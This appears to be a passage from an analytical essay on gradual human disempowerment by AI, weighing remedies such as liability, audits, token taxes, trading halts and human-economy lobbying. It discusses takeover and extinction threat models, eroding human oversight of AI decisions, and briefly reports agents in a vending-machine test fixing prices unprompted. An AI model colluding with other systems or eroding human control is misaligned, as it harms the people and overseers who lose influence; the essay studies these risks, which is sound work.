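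Keeping Bostrom's concept strict allows more exact models. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race in which the first powerful AI prepares to attack and a second prepares to defend itself. Only one survives if the attack is ready before the second AI catches up and builds its defence. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the second AI starts 15 days behind, and its defence takes 3 days. The defence is ready on day 18, so both survive. When they allow for some uncertainty about each of these times, they estimate the chance of a single survivor at about 0.3%.

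Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would see it as good news if several AIs survived. If each AI had a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity, a single winner would probably not be aligned, but about a tenth of a large population would be. Weaker groups can also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. The main danger they discuss is a long war between AI systems that kills human bystanders, though they accept there may be other threats.

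Their model can't detect the production web, because no firm in it is preparing an attack. Measures of market concentration can't detect it either. Competition regulators often add up the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000, while a thousand firms with 0.1% each score 10, whether people or AI systems run them. Someone looking only for a potential dominator would find the low score reassuring. A separate name for such cases, such as Critch's "agent-agnostic process", at least reminds people that there may be a danger even when no firm is ahead.

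Describing the loss from the human side draws attention to the town that sold its grain and the power grid that nobody can run by hand, but it gives no obvious date to act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control might escape notice until people have given up their authority. It also calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, which is missing even for military AI, and suggests that forecasting or long-running studies might eventually detect the process before its worst effects.

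Complaints are a poor warning sign because, as the political theorist Steven Lukes argued, power can shape what people want. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* leaves this kind of power for future work. People's approval of AI decisions is also hard to interpret. Suppose officers reject 12% of the targets that military software proposes, and three years later they reject 1%. The software may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking. To find out, their commanders could mix plainly wrong targets into a simulation. If the officers used to catch nine out of ten of these and now catch two, they have lost much of their control over the software, even though every strike still needs their approval.

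## Choosing interventions when there is no adversary

If officers who have to approve 60 targets an hour no longer catch wrong ones, replacing them probably wouldn't help, because the new officers would also have one minute per target and would stop checking too. Commanders could instead give officers more time, but an enemy that approves its strikes faster might then gain an advantage.

People who want to keep AI-run firms under control face a similar choice. They can change the participants, for example by aligning AI systems better or shutting down one company, or they can change the rules and incentives that apply to every participant. Critch considers both approaches valuable, but *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* offers little help in choosing between them because he wanted to explain the problem before discussing solutions. He thinks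 the problem is solvable but didn't expect the post to convince anyone of that.

### A procedure with four steps

Suppose a country has 20 banks. Some use software that decides on business loans within a minute. The others use loan officers, who take three days, and are losing borrowers. The software lends mostly to automated firms, and the government wants people to keep a say in who gets credit.

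The government should first identify the feedback that sustains the process. Here, slow banks automate because they lose borrowers to faster ones. If they were automating only because shareholders wanted lower costs, speeding up human decisions wouldn't help, but subsidizing loan officers' wages might.

Next, the regulator should ask who would replace any participant it removed. If it closed the most automated bank, borrowers in a hurry would go to the next fastest one. But if all the automated banks rented their software from one supplier, a change to that software would affect them all.

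The government then has to count whose agreement it needs. All 20 banks would have to agree to a voluntary promise to keep loan officers, but the central bank could impose a binding rule alone. If borrowers can easily go abroad, foreign regulators would have to agree to the rule too.

Last, it should find the step after which reversal no longer works. Suppose the banks need at least 300 loan officers to lend without the software. They have 900, lose 200 a year and take two years to train a new one. Only 300 will remain after three years, so the first replacements must be ready by then and must start training by the end of the first year. If the banks miss that deadline, they could still lend smoothly for decades with the software.

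*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that formal authority could persist after effective influence has disappeared, and legal powers can hide this loss. The banks' directors might still have the right to overrule the software when nobody at the banks could tell a good loan from a bad one. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the RAND think tank, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and to keep the expertise and institutional knowledge they would need to do it. A bank could maintain that expertise by letting loan officers decide one application in fifty without the software.

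### Promises and charges

Suppose each of the 20 banks promises that a loan officer will review every large loan. The reviews are expensive, and each bank keeps its promise with probability 0.95. If the banks decide independently, the probability that all of them keep it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To raise that to 95%, each bank would have to keep its promise with a probability of about 99.7%.

Real banks watch each other. The first to skip its reviews would take borrowers from the rest, who would then have a reason to skip theirs. Many of the failures would therefore end with most banks breaking the promise.

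With three banks, the probability that all of them comply rises to 86%. A safeguard that can tolerate a few failures does better. If the reviews protected the public even when up to two of the 20 banks skipped them, the arrangement would succeed 92% of the time. Making every bank 97% reliable would raise the chance that all 20 comply only to 54%.

A government can also change what firms gain by dropping a safeguard. In the game in which two firms decide whether to keep their boards' check-ins, each gains exactly 1 by dropping them, whatever the other does. A charge of 1.5 on dropping them changes the payoffs:

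| | Firm B keeps check-ins | Firm B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps check-ins** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 2.5 |
| **Firm A drops them** | A gets 2.5, B gets 1 | A gets 0.5, B gets 0.5 |

If B keeps its check-ins, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 2.5 by dropping them. If B drops them, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 0.5 by dropping them. Each firm therefore does better by keeping its check-ins, whatever the other does. Any charge above 1 has this effect, and neither firm ends up paying it.

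The charge has to be higher if the government can't always see what firms do. If inspectors caught only one in five of the firms that had stopped their check-ins, the charge would have to exceed 5. It would also have to rise as AI systems became faster, because a firm would then lose more business with each meeting.

A charge on only one of the firms makes that firm worse off. If only A's government imposes it, A keeps its check-ins and gets 1, while B drops its own and gets 4. Without the charge, both would get 2. Strict countries have the same problem in version 1c of the production web. A's government could avoid it by imposing the same charge on whatever B sells in A's country, as long as B needs those customers.

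Kulveit and colleagues also suggest direct limits, such as laws that require human oversight of critical decisions or restrict AI ownership of assets. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it.

### When to act on a participant

Changing or stopping particular participants works best when nobody can quickly take their place. The Dutch government has not let ASML, the sole supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines, sell them to China. Chinese chipmakers have had to use older equipment, so restricting one company has slowed an entire industry. China is trying to build such machines itself, so the restriction has delayed its progress but may not have changed the eventual outcome.

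It also helps if only a few states have to agree and they can check on each other. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections to tell small explosions from earthquakes. France and China didn't join and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards, but the three original signatories had been responsible for most of the fallout. A treaty on check-ins would be hard to verify, like a ban on underground tests, because a skipped board meeting is much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

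The number of AI developers matters for the same reason. If thousands of firms run on models from three companies, an improvement in how those companies train their models changes how every firm is managed. Alignment is then a good way to influence a whole economy, even though it works on individual systems. It becomes less effective if firms can switch to a freely available model whose developer took less care, or if the problem comes from what the firms' owners want.

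In the bank example, the government would do better to regulate the software supplier if there is only one, and to set a rule for all banks if there are many. It could also do both, since a rule takes time to pass and restrictions on the supplier might keep the last loan officers in their jobs until the rule takes effect.

### Agreements to slow down

The most direct structural remedy is for competitors to agree on a pace, which would address the competitive pressure itself. Several heads of AI companies asked for something like this in September 2026. Competition law is an obstacle because it generally treats an agreement between rivals to produce less, or later, as a cartel.

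Firms that agree to limit competition may break the law even if their intentions are good. The National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled the ban illegal, holding that an industry can't defend itself under competition law by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that only Congress can make such an exception.

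US competition law doesn't forbid competitors to lobby for a law together, as the US Supreme Court held in a 1961 case about railway companies that had campaigned against lorry firms. AI companies can therefore ask a government to slow all of them down, even where they couldn't legally agree among themselves to slow down. A government could also exempt safety agreements from competition law, but it would have to make sure that companies weren't using them to keep out newcomers or raise prices.

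People disagree about how long a slowdown could last. A commenter on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* argued that a worldwide halt to large training runs would fail within about ten years. The commenter expected researchers to keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, until advanced AI could be built in small data centres, then on home servers and finally on ordinary computers. Governments would have to monitor ever smaller machines and eventually confiscate some of them. The commenter also thought that limits on computing power would steer researchers towards methods that evade the limits.

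Another reader accepted that a ten-year pause would be difficult but thought even one year would substantially improve humanity's chances. This reader suspected that people use the difficulty of a permanent pause as an excuse for having no pause at all. A pause that will start to fail after ten years can still be worth having if people use the first few years to prepare, for example by passing a law on check-ins or training loan officers.

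### Liability and outside audits

Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a firm gains €1 million a year by dropping its check-ins, but doing so raises the yearly chance of a €200 million accident by one percentage point. If the firm has to pay for accidents, dropping the check-ins costs it €2 million a year on average, so keeping them is more profitable. But if the firm owns only €20 million, it can't lose more than that, and the expected cost falls to €0.2 million, less than the €1 million it gains. Compulsory insurance would restore the incentive to keep the check-ins, because the insurer would charge more for a firm without them.

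List proposes that owners should pay for harm caused by their AI systems, even if the owners did nothing wrong. This rule suits accidents with an identifiable cause and victim. In the production web scenario, however, courts find little harm until it is too late for anyone to collect damages. Liability is therefore a better remedy for careless firms than for a careful industry that gradually takes over farmland.

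Outside auditors can start work before any accident happens. They could check whether a board still meets and whether it ever overrules its AI system. A well-known weakness of audits is that the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001. A government could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund.

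The rules that existed in 2026 dealt mostly with other dangers. A Californian law that took effect in January requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. Both laws apply to the companies that build these models, so a steelmaker that hands its management over to such a model has no duties under either.

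In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. If each of the six independently had a 95% chance of keeping to it, the chance that all six would do so is about 74%. That chance would be lower for a commitment that reduced their market share. The accord could give companies practice with outside auditors before a law requires them, but companies could also cite it as a reason not to pass such a law.

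### Taxes on the use of AI

Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and developers usually charge by the token. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on that price. They want it to replace some of the revenue governments would lose if AI reduced people's wages, and they hope it would slow gradual disempowerment. They urge governments to pass the law while governments still depend on their citizens, but suggest that it take effect only once AI brings transformative growth.

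A company can't easily escape the tax by moving, because it owes the tax where its customers are. If a person in Greece uses a model that runs in a low-tax country, Greece collects the tax. Countries without AI companies of their own would therefore gain revenue too.

A developer could still report too few tokens. Irwin and colleagues would have data centre operators check the count. If that failed, the operators would charge a standard amount based on average use, much as Norway has taxed oil companies on a standard price for their oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. Only these inspections work today, and companies would resist them most because they could expose trade secrets. A firm that ran a free model on its own computers could avoid all three methods, so the proposal also calls for research into tracking advanced chips.

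The tax would do little to stop a production web from forming. Irwin and colleagues would apply it only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so a steelmaker that replaced its managers with AI would pay nothing. Even a tax on business use wouldn't specifically discourage firms from dropping check-ins, since they would pay the same rate either way. Irwin and colleagues also explicitly set aside the more extreme future in which AI systems consume resources as well as produce them, which is the one closest to Critch's story.

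Irwin and colleagues also argue that a token tax is steadier than a tax on computing, because a developer that halves the computing needed for a piece of text would pay half the computing tax but the same token tax. This is true if the tax is a fixed amount per token. Their own example uses a percentage of the price, so the tax would fall whenever the price did.

The main political objection is that the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, could block the tax. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together and point out that the European Union has passed strict laws on data and AI despite American opposition.

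### Emergency halts and competing regulators

A rule can stop everyone in a market at once. American regulators revised the rules for market-wide trading halts after the 2010 crash, and in March 2020 those rules stopped stock trading for 15 minutes on four separate days, each time after a 7% fall. No trader loses business to a rival by obeying such a halt, because the rivals have to stop too.

A badly designed trading halt can make a sell-off worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Prices fell that far twice in the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. Some investors had apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices down faster.

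An AI version of a stock market trading halt might require every large developer to stop certain training for two weeks after a serious incident at any of them. In 2026 the companies paused separately and decided for themselves when to resume. A common rule would remove their fear of falling behind rivals, but it could also give them a reason to hide incidents, or to rush a training run when they expected a halt. Halts would be much harder to apply to firms that supply food and electricity, because people can go without stock trading for 15 minutes more easily than without power.

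Regulators may be too slow. In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market for regulation. A government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to achieve the result at the lowest cost. They argued that this competition would help regulation keep pace with a technology that many people are developing in many places.

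A market of private regulators would be, in Critch's terms, a beneficial agent-agnostic process, because if one regulator failed, another would take over its customers. The danger is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The scheme gives the government less to do, but still depends on it to measure results and withdraw licences. It also works better for accidents, which people can count, than for a slow loss of human influence.

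### Cooperation between AI systems

Critch wants more researchers to study how AI systems, and the companies and countries that use them, could make agreements they would keep. In 2021 he complained that few of the researchers who worried about extinction also had a technical interest in how groups of agents behave. He named *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Allan Dafoe and researchers from DeepMind, as an exception. This research would address the bargaining failure that leads boards to drop their check-ins.

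Shulman doubted that people need to do much technical work on cooperation, arguing that AI systems can do it themselves once they are smart and aligned with their users. He thought the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, between the people developing AI. Christiano was also sceptical of most of the technical work Critch recommended.

One commenter argued for starting sooner because leaders may hand military decisions to AI systems that are bad at avoiding conflict. Leaders might only find this out in time if researchers had already built realistic simulations and methods for examining how the systems reason about each other. The same research could also help AI systems cooperate against people. In Andon Labs' vending machine test, the agents fixed prices without being trained to cooperate.

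Kulveit and colleagues also suggest using AI as delegates that represent people's interests and work fast enough to keep up with automated firms. A tenant's delegate could read a 60-page lease in seconds and negotiate with the landlord's software at any hour. This might reduce the pressure to remove people from the process, because a person with a fast delegate no longer slows others down.

A delegate that helps its user can harm somebody else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated simple grid worlds in which an assistant tries to increase one person's ability to act while another person is present. In 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, the bystander lost some of their own ability to act. The result depended strongly on the assistant's goal and capability, so better design could reduce the harm. These percentages don't show how often this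 would happen outside the simulations.

People without a delegate could suffer in similar ways. If delegates book every specialist appointment as soon as it becomes available, patients who phone the clinic will wait longer. A government could give everyone the same delegate, but then most of their decisions would go through a single supplier.

### Measuring who decides

All of these remedies require people to notice that they are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of popular films, music and writing that people create. For governments, they suggest measuring how complicated laws have become, as a sign of whether people can still understand them.

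Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking over time how many people belong to "decisive coalitions", groups that can settle a matter by themselves. Suppose a bank's credit committee has five members and needs three votes to approve a loan. If AI systems hold two of the seats, the three people can approve a loan on their own, but the AI systems need at least one human vote. If one person retires and an AI system takes the seat, the AI systems can approve loans on their own and the people need an AI vote. Counting seats would record this as a rise from 40% AI to 60%, no larger than the rise from any other replacement, even though it changes who controls the committee.

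The measure would miss people who always vote as the software recommends. The bank could find them by mixing some obviously bad applications into the committee's work, as the commanders could with wrong targets. Individuals are also easier to study than institutions. Sharma and colleagues could examine 1.5 million conversations because one company had stored them, while no single organisation has records of how thousands of companies reach their decisions. A government would have to require firms to report this, and firms might respond by keeping a human signature on every form.

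Measurement can make other remedies possible, though it doesn't change anyone's incentives. For example, a charge on firms that drop check-ins can't work if nobody knows which firms have dropped them.

### Industries that serve human bodies

Critch's own remedy is an AI healthtech business. Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, divides the economy into a "machine economy" of industries needed to make and maintain machines, such as mining, construction and freight, and a "human economy" of industries that serve people but not machines, such as health care, farming and education. He fears that the machine economy could grow while the human economy shrinks, until the machine economy can run without people as workers or customers.

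He estimated the chance of extinction by this route at about 50%, in addition to a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first very capable AI systems. In 2021 he had given a similar outcome a probability of at least 10%. All three figures are personal judgments.

His explanation had changed too. In 2021 he mainly blamed competitive pressure. In 2024 he added that between 1% and 10% of people would willingly tolerate the end of humanity, for instance because they care more about their own goals or see AI as humanity's child. He also argued that the change would make this minority steadily more powerful. He based this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, but AI researchers may not resemble the general public. If he is right, obedient AI doesn't solve the problem, because some of the people it obeys would accept the end of humanity.

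Critch wants people to act as a special interest group. Companies often gain influence over the agencies that regulate them, which economists call regulatory capture, and he wants humanity to do the same, to the machines' disadvantage. Hospitals, farms and schools have a commercial interest in laws that keep people alive and well, and can afford to lobby for them if they also earn a good share of the profits from AI. He also supports laws that require human involvement in industry, and thinks businesses would help get them passed.

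Critch prefers health care to other human industries partly because it is less likely to alarm rival countries. He expects the United States would worry less if China developed much better hospitals than if it developed much better education or entertainment, which could double as propaganda. Health care would also give AI developers practice in looking after people while respecting their consent. Critch runs a company in this field, so he has a financial interest in the argument, but he also chose the field because of it. According to his replies under *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the company uses AI to collect patients' medical records, research their questions and prepare them for doctors' appointments.

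Readers' main objection was about power, with one asking how people could maintain regulatory capture without the economic, political or military strength to enforce it. Critch answered that, almost by definition, people must keep some economic or political power over machines to survive, and that health care is one place where they still have it because they are its final customers. This explains why he starts with health care, but not how health care would keep its influence.

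Another reader argued that machines can expand so quickly that any industry limited to people will soon be tiny by comparison. For example, health care makes up about 18% of the American economy. If it doubled while everything else grew a hundredfold, its share would fall to about 0.4%.

Small industries can still be influential. Farming produces less than 2% of the European Union's output, yet farm subsidies take up about a third of the EU's budget. But European farmers' influence depends on governments that respond to votes, road blockades and public sympathy for food producers. Critch's plan therefore looks more promising as a way to keep governments responsive early on than as a defence once they have stopped responding.

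The plan could also succeed but still leave people with little influence. A hospital chain needs living patients who can pay, so it has reason to lobby for their survival and incomes, but this gives it no reason to want them in charge of anything. It also earns more from treating some illnesses than from preventing them.

A later commenter said that the post had never made a full case for its plan and probably hadn't convinced anyone to adopt it for the right reasons. Another reader suggested a cheaper approach. People who strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power, so the obstacle may be that they disagree about whether it is coming or what would prevent it. AI that helped people reach accurate conclusions could then do more good than a new industry. This approach suits a slow process particularly well because people would have years to use such tools.

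### Remedies that rivals escape or that concentrate power

Some remedies fail because rivals can relocate, as the automated companies do in version 1c. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, addressed this by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined it. A factory that moved to one of those countries gained little because it lost most of its customers. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol.

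An agreement on AI could restrict trade in the same way, for example by refusing imports from firms whose boards don't meet. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for banned chemicals, but they can't tell from a steel beam whether a person supervised its production. That would take audits at the factory, which the exporting country would have to allow. The restrictions would also work only while the countries inside the agreement were the more attractive market. If automated firms sold mostly to each other, losing human customers would hardly hurt them.

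Other remedies work by giving somebody more power. One commenter on Critch's plan wanted governments to take over the development of advanced AI and continue it cautiously behind military-grade security. This would end the race between companies within a country and free researchers from having to sell products. The commenter listed theft, weapons development and other misuse among the risks. Rival governments might also race each other, and whoever controlled a successful project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which no firm in the production web has.

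Redistribution carries a milder version of this risk. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if a state taxes AI firms and supports its citizens with the money, people come to depend on the state while the state no longer depends on their taxes. The money protects people economically but leaves them more vulnerable to the government. A fund in which every citizen owned a share that no minister could take away would reduce that danger, though a government could still change the law.

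Costly rules can concentrate power among companies too. A yearly audit that costs €5 million would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns €50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns €10 million. Exempting small firms solves this but gives large ones a reason to split into smaller firms.

Time limits make emergency powers less dangerous. For example, a regulator might be able to impose a 90-day ban on farmland purchases by AI-run firms, which would lapse unless the legislature renewed it. The regulator could then act quickly without gaining permanent control over who owns land. But the firms would know when the ban was due to end, and could spend the 90 days lobbying the legislature or preparing to buy as soon as it lapsed.
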